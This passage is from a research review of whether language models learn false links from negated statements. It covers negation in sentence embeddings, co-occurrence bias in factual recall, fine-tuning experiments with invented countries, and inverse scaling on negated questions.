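Antonyms are close in word embeddings because they can replace each other in sentences. The association argument depends instead on a link between a subject and a predicate that occur together. Levy and Goldberg mention "Canada" and "snow" as words that people readily associate. They often appear in the same passage, so they have a high PMI, but few sentences about snow still make sense with "Canada" in its place, so their word vectors need not be similar. Zorbs and swimming are also linked by occurring together, not by being interchangeable. The closeness of "large" and "small" therefore doesn't show whether a denial links zorbs with swimming.

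The comparison with antonyms works better for whole phrases. "Can swim" and "can not swim" fit into many of the same texts, as "hot" and "cold" do, so a model might represent them similarly. That would support premise 3, since similar vectors increase carry-over.

Static embeddings can't test this because "swim" has the same vector in every sentence, so the vector can't record that a particular sentence contains "not". *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) notes that contextual models such as BERT usually have more than one vector per word. A transformer computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, so its vector for "swim" can differ between "A zorb can swim" and "A zorb can not swim". Experiments are needed to tell whether the difference is large enough to matter.

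### Do current sentence embeddings separate a sentence from its negation?

Some evidence comes from sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. Today's models compute this vector with a transformer, so it could in principle reflect a "not", but they often still give a sentence and its negation very similar vectors.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters judged a paraphrase about a polar bear study to be almost identical in meaning. But in eight of nine embedding models, the sentence was closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and in the ninth, the negation and the paraphrase were equally close. The sentence's similarity to its negation was between 0.93 and 0.97.

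That example makes the models look worse than they are. Across a set of near-paraphrases, Cao found that a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases. In one family of models, even sentences that people rated as unrelated had similarities of 0.6 or more, so 0.97 is less extreme on that scale than it sounds.

Much of the closeness comes from shared wording. A negation usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the sentence. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) compared reversed instructions with faithful restatements, and the reversal moved the vector less in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the pairs for the number of shared words, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best models then ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The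 test sets were small, with ten pairs in each condition.

Embedding models are also sensitive to wording in text without negation. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements and found that similarity followed the spelling of the numbers more than their size. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

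The problem affects search. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested search on three document collections after adding altered documents that deny certain facts. Two recent embedding models then found fewer of the relevant facts, and in two of the three collections their coverage fell more than that of a simple keyword search. In the worst case, the share of a topic's facts covered by the top 20 results fell by 25 and 27 percentage points for the embedding models and by 16 for keyword search.

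As with antonyms, embeddings can contain information about negation even when similarity scores are poor. Cao used 200 labelled examples to find the dimensions that respond to negation and gave them more weight. This raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% on a harder test with three possible paraphrases, without changing the models. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for text encoders that match captions to images. Adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the similarity score reflected this shift poorly.

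It may be harder to recover what a "not" applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examines models that match descriptions to audio recordings. In one model, negating a sound in a description moved the vector only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound. Descriptions that negated different sounds from the same list had a similarity of 0.90. This resembles the static embedding that cannot distinguish a zorb that digs from one that swims, except that these vectors still differ somewhat.

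### How the training objective differs

Sentence embedding models learn from a different task than language models do. Most of them start from a language model, but their further training is contrastive, which means that it draws some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. A common loss for one text q, which Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, also use, is:

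loss = −ln [ e^sim(q, p) / ( e^sim(q, p) + Σ e^sim(q, n) ) ]

Here p is a text that should be close to q, each n is a text that should be far away, and sim is cosine similarity. The texts n are often picked at random from the rest of the training data, so most are about a different topic, and a model can do well by recognising the topic. Suppose q is "Zorbs can swim", p is a paraphrase with similarity 0.9, and the only n is a recipe with similarity 0.1. The loss is 0.37, and learning what "not" means would not lower it. If n is instead "Zorbs can not swim", also with similarity 0.9, the loss is 0.69, and the model can reduce it only by separating the two sentences.

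Truong and colleagues made this change by generating negated versions of about 31,000 sentences to serve as n and versions with words like "probably" to serve as p, then training an existing embedding model on them. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" moved slightly closer to the original, from 0.78 to 0.85, so the model had not simply learned to push away every sentence with a negative word. They attribute the original weakness to the distributional hypothesis. But they largely removed it in this example by choosing different training pairs, which suggests that the usual choice of pairs is at least part of the cause.

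Next-token prediction rewards a model for taking "not" into account wherever later words depend on it, as with the fence around the zorb's pond, whereas an embedding model may not be penalized for ignoring it. Next-token prediction also doesn't require a model to place whole sentences near or far from each other.

If this difference matters, the same underlying network should handle negation better as a text generator than as an embedding model. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. In its test, two documents differ only in a negation, and each of two search queries fits one of them. A model scores only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing gives 25%, while a model that ignores the negation scores zero because it puts the same document first both times.

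An embedding model built on Qwen2-7B scored 19.0%, and a version of Qwen2-7B that ranked the documents by generating text scored 36.9%. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 19.7% and 46.3%. However, the generators had an advantage because they processed the query and both documents together, while an embedding model processes each text separately. In the smallest pair of models, the generator did no better than the embedding model, scoring 11.4% against 11.8%.

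Another model, GritLM, avoids the problem of reading the documents together. It is based on Mistral-7B and was trained both to generate text and to produce embeddings. Using only its embeddings, it scored 39.0%, about twice the score of the other embedding model based on Mistral-7B. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that the combined training may be the reason, but GritLM's training data also differed.

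A similarity of 0.95 between a sentence and its negation is weak evidence for premise 3, because carry-over depends on the language model's own vectors and parameters, and contrastive training changes both. The similar gradients that Qin and colleagues measured are better evidence because they come from models that predict the next token.

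## Does frequent mention strengthen a link whatever the text says?

The more often a subject and an answer appear together in the training text, the more reliably a language model recalls the fact that connects them. When it gets such a fact wrong, it often names something else that frequently appears with the subject. Both findings fit the association argument, but the studies count assertions and denials alike, and denials are probably too rare to affect the results. An experiment with invented countries addresses the question more directly, because it tests whether a newly learned link depends on the word "not".

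### Recall and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The language model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

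People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so the difficulty of rare facts does not seem to explain the models' results. The models' accuracy also depended on how often the subject and answer appeared together, not just on how well known each was. Among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents, the total number of documents about the subject, or about the answer, no longer predicted accuracy.

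To test whether the documents cause the recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then removed the documents for a sample of the questions and trained another model on the rest. These documents made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had many documents in the full collection.

This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it doesn't show what in them matters. Deleting a document removes the two names and also any sentence that states the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the counted documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant and 40% contained nothing relevant. Even at that rate, 10,000 documents would include more than 3,000 that state the fact, and those could explain the recall without the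 others.

### Frequent companions as wrong answers

Wrong answers are more informative because they show what a model falls back on. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, give the hypothetical example of a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because Toronto appears with Canada more often than Ottawa does. They call this co-occurrence bias, and they found real errors of the same kind in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about where Tim Mitchell was born, it chose London over the correct answer, Detroit. London appears with his name in 246 training documents, and Detroit in 19. GPT-J also chose Google over Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs.

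In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the word it chose shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. For facts whose right answer appeared in only about 1% of the subject's documents, the share was 95%. This is partly because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than such a rare right answer. But GPT-J's answers to these questions appeared, on average, in 26% of the subject's documents, probably far more than random errors would.

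Kang and Choi also tried a method that uses no language model. From a list of suitable answers, such as cities for a question about a capital, it always picked the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. It was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a fact, because counting documents would have given the correct answer for most facts in this test.

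These are correlations, and popular pairs differ from rare ones in many ways. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the effect of co-occurrence in 32 models. Retraining them all on altered text would have been impractical, so they compared pairs that appear together equally often but differ in whether the object is the one that appears most often with the subject. They concluded that this difference affects models' answers, whatever relation the question is about. The conclusion depends on their assumptions about which other factors could influence an answer.

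They also point out that relying on association can be sensible. If a model's training text didn't include the birthplace of the physicist Enrico Fermi, an Italian city would be a reasonable guess. However, their test facts came from a database built on Wikipedia, so the models had almost certainly been trained on them in some form.

Co-occurrence bias is not enough to establish the association argument. Toronto appears with Canada mostly in ordinary true sentences, such as those that place Toronto in Canada. A model that names Toronto as the capital is applying a link learned from one relation to another. This shows that a model can extend a link between names beyond what the text states, but not that it forms a link when the text denies one.

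In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of error and add that models can be confident when they make it. They asked six models about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. In 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. For example, ChatGPT might name a film's producer as its director.

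Confidence here is the probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, confidence and co-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.66, after controlling for how well known each name was. For basketball players the correlation was only 0.04, perhaps because players and their birthplaces rarely appear together in more than a few documents. These results concern the answers a model gives, and don't test whether it would judge a statement to be true.

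*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) comes closer to studying judgement by examining how models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more likely to answer "yes" when their training text supported the second sentence, whether or not that sentence followed from the first. The interesting case for the association argument would be a sentence that appears in training text only where someone denies it.

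### Do larger models outgrow the effect?

The evidence on model size is mixed. Kang and Choi found that accuracy still depended on co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to estimate the counts from another model's training text. Ni and colleagues compared three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. Among wrong answers about films, the correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was no weaker with 32 billion parameters (0.23) than with seven billion (0.20).

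By contrast, *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could give the identifier of a concept in a formal catalogue. When weaker models were wrong, they tended to choose concepts that are common on the web. This tendency was slight in GPT-3.5 and absent in GPT-4. The two results are compatible, because frequency could stop influencing which wrong answers a model chooses while the model is still most confident in the frequent ones.

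In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed models through training, asking them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each stage, they checked which of three things best predicted the model's answer: how often each country had appeared in its training data so far, the order of the countries in the question, or the countries' actual sizes.

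Chan and colleagues first trained small models on ordinary text mixed with examples of correct comparisons. Early on, these models tended to choose the country mentioned more often in their training text. Next they favoured the country in a particular position in the question, such as the one mentioned last. If correct comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, the models eventually learned to compare the sizes, but at 0.01% they never did. At 1% they skipped the position stage. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, so the uneven mentions seem to cause it.

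The same order appeared in OLMo 2, a family of open models trained only on ordinary text. The versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare the actual areas of countries, while those with one and seven billion did not.

Half of the questions in this study asked which of two things was smaller. This makes the study relevant to negation, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the right answer while leaving almost all the words the same, much as adding "not" does. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest OLMo 2 model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers for eight of the nine types of "smaller" question, even though the more frequent name was usually wrong. At that point the model seems to have been choosing familiar names regardless of the word that reversed the question.

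If negation follows the same path, frequent mention would matter most early in training and in small models, whatever the text says. This agrees with Rende and colleagues' finding that transformers learn simple patterns before interactions. But Chan and colleagues tested how models read a question, not what they learn from a training sentence. Also, the frequency bias in their small models shrank but never disappeared.

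### How a text mentions a pair

Even for recall, frequency is only part of the explanation. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to one billion parameters on Wikipedia. They labelled every mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team", so they could find the passages in each model's training data that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The number of these passages tracked accuracy better than the popularity of either the subject or the answer.

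But the models also forgot facts between checkpoints, and they forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. Among pairs that shared more than 1,000 passages, a larger proportion of the passages named both sides explicitly when a model got the fact right. So some mentions seem to teach a model more than others, although this too is a correlation.

Mentions of a subject under one name can help a model recall facts about it under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the subject, such as "The New York Times" and "NYT". For the models whose training text is public, they also counted how often each name appeared in it. Accuracy was higher when the name used in the question was more frequent in the training text, and also when the text mentioned the subject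 more often under any name.

Each effect was small once Nishida and colleagues controlled for the other. In the largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, the partial correlations were 0.08 and 0.06. Still, a link that carries over from one name to another reflects more than how often two particular words appear together.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from much smaller models. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of a scene and one for speech. The models learned a link between the two tokens that co-occurrence counts could not fully explain.

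### Denials in the counts

None of the studies reported here counts negated mentions separately. Nishida and colleagues divide their counts by name, and Gottesman and colleagues by whether a mention is explicit. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a typical method, which counts any sentence that names both sides of a fact as an occurrence of that fact. A sentence such as "Boeing did not make the engines of the Boeing 747" would therefore count as a statement that Boeing makes the 747.

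The correlation between frequency and recall would look almost the same whether denials strengthen a link, weaken it or have no effect. Suppose 1,000 documents mention a subject with its answer, and 20 of them deny the connection. If a denial strengthens the link as much as an assertion does, the effective count is 1,000. If it has no effect, the count is 980, and if it cancels out an assertion, the count is 960. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in the count, the difference between 960 and 1,000 changes accuracy by about 0.2 points, which no study of this kind could detect.

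The figure of 20 is invented, but the true share may well be lower. These studies test true facts, and people rarely write that Paris is not the capital of France. They are more likely to deny things that others wrongly believe, such as that Toronto is the capital of Canada. So if denials have an effect, it is more likely to show up in the wrong answers.

One could compare two wrong answers that appear with the subject equally often, only one of which writers often reject as an answer to the question. If models chose the rejected answer more often, that would fit the association argument but not prove it. Many people make the mistakes that are often corrected, so the training data will also contain some text that states the rejected answer as true.

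Rewriting the training text avoids this problem. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for facts that a model learned between two checkpoints. They take the documents from that part of training that mention a fact's subject and object together, edit them so that the two no longer appear together, and repeat that part of training. They found that co-occurrence affects which facts a model learns but does not fully explain it.

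The same procedure could test the association argument by changing "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is not Paris" in every document, rather than removing a name. The two names would still appear together just as often, so any change in recall would come from what the sentences state. If the model still learned to answer "Paris", co-occurrence would be enough to teach the link.

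### An experiment with invented countries

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used another method to separate co-occurrence from what a text conveys. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital and made each capital famous for an animal, so no model could have known these facts beforehand. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then wrote two kinds of training text.

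The Narrative text states each fact directly in ten different affirmative sentences, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". Copperton is the only city that appears with Andoria in this text.

The Referencing text conveys the same facts indirectly. In one version, a passage gives four cities different colours, with Copperton in green, and then adds that the capital of Andoria is green. The other two versions are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is a letter. Each passage includes three other cities chosen at random, so Copperton is no longer the only city mentioned with Andoria. To learn the fact, a model has to connect the country to the city through the colour or the letter.

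Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, LLaMA 3 with eight and 70 billion parameters and Gemma with seven billion, on one text or the other. They then calculated two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | ¬r, h)

Here h is the country, r is the relation "capital city", t is the right city, t′ is another city picked at random, and ¬ means negation. For Andoria, the comparison ratio is the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" divided by the probability of another city, such as "Brightwater", after the same words. The negation ratio is the same probability of "Copperton" divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

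Suppose that after "is", a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 90% and "Brightwater" 0.1%. The comparison ratio is 900, so the model has clearly linked Andoria with Copperton. If it also gives "Copperton" 90% after "is not", the negation ratio is 1, and the link does not depend on "not".

Narrative training gave similar results. The comparison ratio was high and the negation ratio stayed close to 1, even though the training text gave each fact in ten different wordings. After Referencing training, both ratios were clearly above 1.

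How well the models could use the facts also depended on the kind of text. The table shows accuracy in percent on simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Andoria?", and on two-hop questions, which combine two facts, such as "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?"

| Model and training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
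| LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Narrative | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Referencing | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B, Narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, Referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Narrative training mostly teaches a model which words appear together, while Referencing training teaches it the fact. Simple questions don't reveal the difference, because a model can answer them by naming the only thing that appeared with the subject in training.

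The multiple-choice scores should be read with some caution, because two of the three versions of the Referencing text are multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningless for a model that has practised on the same format. The two-hop scores are better evidence, because neither text contains questions of that kind. They also show that Narrative training helped somewhat, since LLaMA 3 8B scored 38.8%, compared with the 5% expected from picking one of the 20 animals at random.

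Indirect text also worked better with real facts. Training LLaMA 3 8B on plain statements of facts recently added to Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 27.4% to 61.3% on questions that combine several facts. Training it on a version rewritten in the Referencing style raised accuracy to 74.6%.

### Two places for one fact

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the models had stored what they learned. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and fine-tuning changes the parameters in all of them. The researchers reset the parameters to their original values one layer after another, once from the input side and once from the output side, and measured accuracy after each reset.

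After Narrative training, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers, nearest the input. After Referencing training, answers to both types of question depended on changes in the lowest third. This suggests that Narrative training left two traces of the same fact: a strong one in the middle layers, which was enough for simple questions, and a weak one in the lowest third, which the model could use more flexibly.

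Zhang and colleagues think the strong trace prevents the weak one from developing. Once a model predicts "Copperton" almost perfectly, it has little left to learn from the text. To restart learning, they reset the upper two thirds of the model's layers after training and trained it on the same text again. They call this method active forgetting.

In LLaMA 3 8B, active forgetting raised multiple-choice accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3% and two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lower layers from the start did not have this effect, apparently because the model learned the co-occurrence in those layers instead. On the real facts from Wikipedia, active forgetting raised accuracy on combined questions from 61.3% to 66.2%.

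These gains support the idea that an easily learned link can get in the way of a more useful one. But they are much smaller than the gains from Referencing text, so the wording of the training text mattered more than the training method. The results for active forgetting cover question answering but not the negation ratio, so they do not show whether the method makes a model more sensitive to "not".

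### From affirmations to denials

A negation ratio near 1 means that training on "is Copperton" raised the probability of "Copperton" about as much after "is not" as after "is". In the toy model, this corresponds to a spillover ratio near 1. Qin and colleagues found the same kind of carry-over when they edited facts in older models, and here it also appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters.

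The association argument, however, concerns training on denials. The direction makes little difference for a single small step, but Zhang and colleagues trained their models for three to 20 passes through the text. Over that much training, the two directions can have different effects, mainly because of competition from "not".

Suppose a model trains on "The capital city of Andoria is not Copperton" until it gives "not" a probability of 95% after "is", and "Copperton" 90% after "is not". If the carry-over is complete, "Copperton" also gets 90% of the remaining probability after "is", which is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. The negation ratio is then 0.045 / 0.90 = 0.05, which looks as if the model had learned the denial perfectly. But if someone asks for the capital of Andoria and the model has to reply with a name, "not" is an unlikely next word, and the model might well answer "Copperton". After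 training on denials, the negation ratio could hide exactly the effect expected from the association argument, so an experiment would also need to include simple questions.

A ratio near 1 could also arise because the Narrative text contains no sentence with "is not", so nothing in it trains the model on what should follow those words. Any of the other 19 capitals would correctly complete "The capital city of Andoria is not", but Copperton is the only city the model has learned to connect with Andoria. A few sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is not Brightwater" might be enough to change this, for the same reason that contrasting sentences correct spillover in the toy model.

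This can't be the full explanation, because the Referencing text also contains no "is not", and the ratio still rose above 1. The difference may come from where the city appears. In the Narrative text, "Copperton" often comes directly after "The capital city of Andoria is", so training raises its probability there, and the increase carries over to the nearly identical wording with "not". In the Referencing text it never appears there, so when the model later completes that sentence, it has to rely more on what it had already learned about how such sentences work, including how "not" changes them. If so, a denial that repeats the wording of the false claim is most likely to cause spillover, and an indirect one may cause less.

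If training on denials leaves a link like the one from Narrative training, the consequences might be limited. Those models could name Copperton in reply to a simple question but often failed to use the fact in a two-hop question. A model that picked up a false link from denials might likewise assert the claim when asked directly but not rely on it elsewhere. Even a model that learned the denial correctly might repeat that Copperton is not the capital of Andoria but fail to take this into account when a question depends on it.

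## Can models tell a negated sentence from an affirmative one, and does size help?

If a model processed "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly" in the same way, it could not learn different things from them, and the association argument would almost have to be right. Some early language models came close to doing this. Newer ones respond to "not" much more reliably, and larger models now mostly do better than smaller ones, but the results still depend heavily on the form of the test. Nearly all of these tests put the negation in the prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it, rather than in the training text.

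### Filling gaps in negated sentences

Kassner and Schütze based their test on LAMA, a collection of cloze probes (sentences with a gap for the model to fill) that test factual knowledge. Most of the probes come from templates such as "X was born in ___". Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into each template or question by hand, producing 42,867 negated probes such as "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___".

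Five models, including two sizes of BERT, ranked the possible words for each original probe and its negated version. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if "not" leaves the order unchanged, was mostly above 0.85. Changing the subject of a sentence, for example from Einstein to Newton, usually altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

In the best-known example, the larger BERT model completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It gave "fly" a higher probability in the negated sentence than in the affirmative one, about 74% compared with 61%.

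Kassner and Schütze also counted how often a model's first choice stayed the same when "not" was added, and these results are more encouraging. For the larger BERT model, the share ranged from 0.3% to 54%, depending on the group of facts, so the first choice changed in at least 46% of cases in every group. Some of the changes were improvements. For example, the model completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari", and both sentences are true. But almost any change in wording can affect a model's first choice, so the count alone doesn't show that BERT understood the negation.

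In a second experiment, which they call mispriming, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer in front of probes that the larger BERT model had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model answered "talk". When the inserted word was a wrong answer the model had already ranked highly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 70%, depending on the group of facts. Most of this drop remained even with 20 unrelated sentences between the inserted word and the probe. Inserting a random word lowered accuracy less.

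Mispriming is an example of greater accessibility, the mildest of the three outcomes, because "Talk?" doesn't assert anything about birds. A word becomes more likely because it has just appeared, whatever the text says about it. A denial in a prompt could have the same effect. But this effect lasts only while the word is in the prompt, whereas according to the association argument, training causes a lasting change.

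### Why negated gaps are hard to score

A cloze probe forces an answer, so, as Kassner and Schütze point out, their models had no way to respond "I don't know". The models' probabilities were somewhat lower for negated probes overall, but no probability cut-off separated the right affirmative answers from the wrong negated ones.

A gap in a negated sentence also has far more correct answers than one in an affirmative sentence. Birds cannot read, vote, drive or play chess, and a model has to divide its probability among all such answers. Suppose "fly" drops from 60% after "Birds can" to 5% after "Birds cannot", and the other 95% is spread over a thousand true answers, none with more than 1%. "Fly" is still the first choice, so the model fails a test based only on first choices, although it would write something true 95% of the time. This doesn't explain BERT's answer about birds, because its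 probability for "fly" went up, but it may explain some of the other errors.

Another problem is that a model learns to predict what people write, and people write only a small part of what is true. For "The capital of X is not ___", BERT's top answers were words like "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze consider these answers appropriate, since people write such sentences more often than they write that a country's capital is not Paris.

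Later work suggested that these tests had made models look worse than they were. According to *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) used closely matched sentences that varied in structure and in the names, genders and professions of the people in them. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the models did respond to negation and that their difficulties had more to do with the context in which the tasks placed it.

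### When larger models did worse

Truong and colleagues found that larger models made more mistakes when filling in blanks in negated sentences. They used 3,360 sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller" and "drug". They measured error as the share of probability among a model's top answers that went to words on the list. The error was 0.083 for a model with six billion parameters and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

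Part of this increase may come from larger models having learned more facts, rather than from poorer handling of negation. A small model that hasn't learned what ibuprofen is is unlikely to write "painkiller", whether or not the sentence contains "not". The score counts only the listed words as errors, so it doesn't penalise the model for writing nonsense.

Truong and colleagues also tried putting the affirmative sentence first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___". The error score rose sharply, and it rose even further when they replaced "expectorant" with a meaningless placeholder. They concluded that the models were mainly repeating a word from the prompt, not predicting one associated with the subject. These errors therefore look more like mispriming than the effect of the stored link that the association argument predicts.

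The decline was more striking on multiple-choice questions. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions. One winner, NeQA, consists of questions with "not" inserted, such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". People agreed with the official answers 98% of the time.

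Small models scored about 50%, as if they were guessing. But many models trained with more than about 10^22 arithmetic operations scored below 50%, including the larger versions of GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several research models from Anthropic. They chose "dog" more often than "pigeon".

McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to an easier task contained within the harder one. To answer correctly, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog and also take "not" into account. A model that has learned neither will guess and be right half the time, while one that has learned only that a beagle is a dog will confidently choose the wrong option. They therefore expected scores to recover once models became large enough to learn to take "not" into account.

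### How knowledge and negation combine

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation in detail. It expanded the NeQA test to 1,718 two-option questions, some of them taken from negated LAMA. The negation could be "isn't", "can't", a prefix as in "unable", or an instruction to choose the wrong answer.

The main experiments used 100 questions, drawn from those whose affirmative versions larger models answered better than smaller ones. This selection makes the effect of size easier to see, but it may also exaggerate how common the decline is.

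The study compared 17 models from four families: GPT-3, a related series with further training to match human values, and models from the companies Cohere and AI21 Labs. Each model answered the questions with three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with a hint, and the question with worked examples that showed step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-3 showed a different trend with each of the three prompts. With the question alone, accuracy fell from 54% for the smallest version to 33% for the largest, which is inverse scaling. With a hint, it fell from 55% to 35% and then recovered to 51%, a U-shaped trend. With worked examples, it rose from 48% to 65%, as expected of larger models. Worked examples also produced an upward trend in the other three families.

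To explain these differences, Zhang and colleagues separately measured how well models answered the original affirmative questions and how well they told those questions from their negated versions. Accuracy on the affirmative questions rose fairly steadily with model size. Accuracy at telling the two versions apart followed an S-shaped curve, staying near chance in small models and then rising quickly. In the series with further training, it rose from 51% to 95% between one version of the largest model and the next.

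They combined the two abilities in a simple formula. Let q be the model's accuracy on affirmative questions, and s the probability that it treats a negated question differently from an affirmative one. Then

accuracy on negated questions = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

The first term covers questions where the model knows the affirmative answer and correctly reverses it. The second covers questions where the model gets the affirmative answer wrong and also ignores "not", so the two mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues derive s from the model's accuracy at telling negated questions from affirmative ones. An accuracy of 50%, which is the same as guessing, gives an s of 0, and 100% gives an s of 1.

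Here is an invented family of four models:

| Model | Accuracy on affirmative questions (q) | Probability of responding to "not" (s) | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 34% |
| Large | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Very large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Both abilities improve or stay level with each increase in model size, yet accuracy on negated questions first falls and then rises. Testing only the small and medium models would therefore show inverse scaling, even though accuracy improves steadily from the medium model upward.

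The formula is easier to interpret in a rearranged form:

accuracy on negated questions − 0.5 = 2 × (q − 0.5) × (s − 0.5)

Any gain in knowledge lowers the score on negated questions if s is below one half and raises it if s is above one half.

The largest GPT-3 model answered 76% of the affirmative questions correctly. If it had ignored "not" completely, it would have scored 24% on the negated ones, and it actually scored 33% when given the question alone. The next-largest model would have scored 39% and actually scored 36%. Knowing the answers while almost completely ignoring "not" accounts for most of the decline. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also intend the formula to explain the direction of the trends, not to predict exact scores.

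A model that chose "dog" probably did so because it had learned from affirmative text that beagles are dogs, and "not" had too little effect to change its answer. Inverse scaling on NeQA is therefore not evidence that "not" pushes models towards the denied answer.

### Better prompts and more negated text

Further training improved how models handled some uses of negation but not others. Truong and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. In one test, the models had to decide whether a sentence containing a negation was true, false or neither, given another sentence. GPT-3 was correct 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and InstructGPT was correct 64% of the time. Adding a note to the prompt that the question involved negation raised InstructGPT's score to 67%.

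However, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at filling gaps in negated sentences, with an error score of 0.195 compared with 0.172. The training had made the model much better at judging negated sentences but no better at completing them, which is another reason to treat assertion and judgement separately. InstructGPT's training data are not public, and Truong and colleagues caution that they may have included similar judgement tasks.

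The amount of negation in the training text also matters. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction to fine-tune several sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on film reviews followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good". A small share of the examples used the negated form "This does not suggest it is" instead. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete both kinds of sentence correctly.

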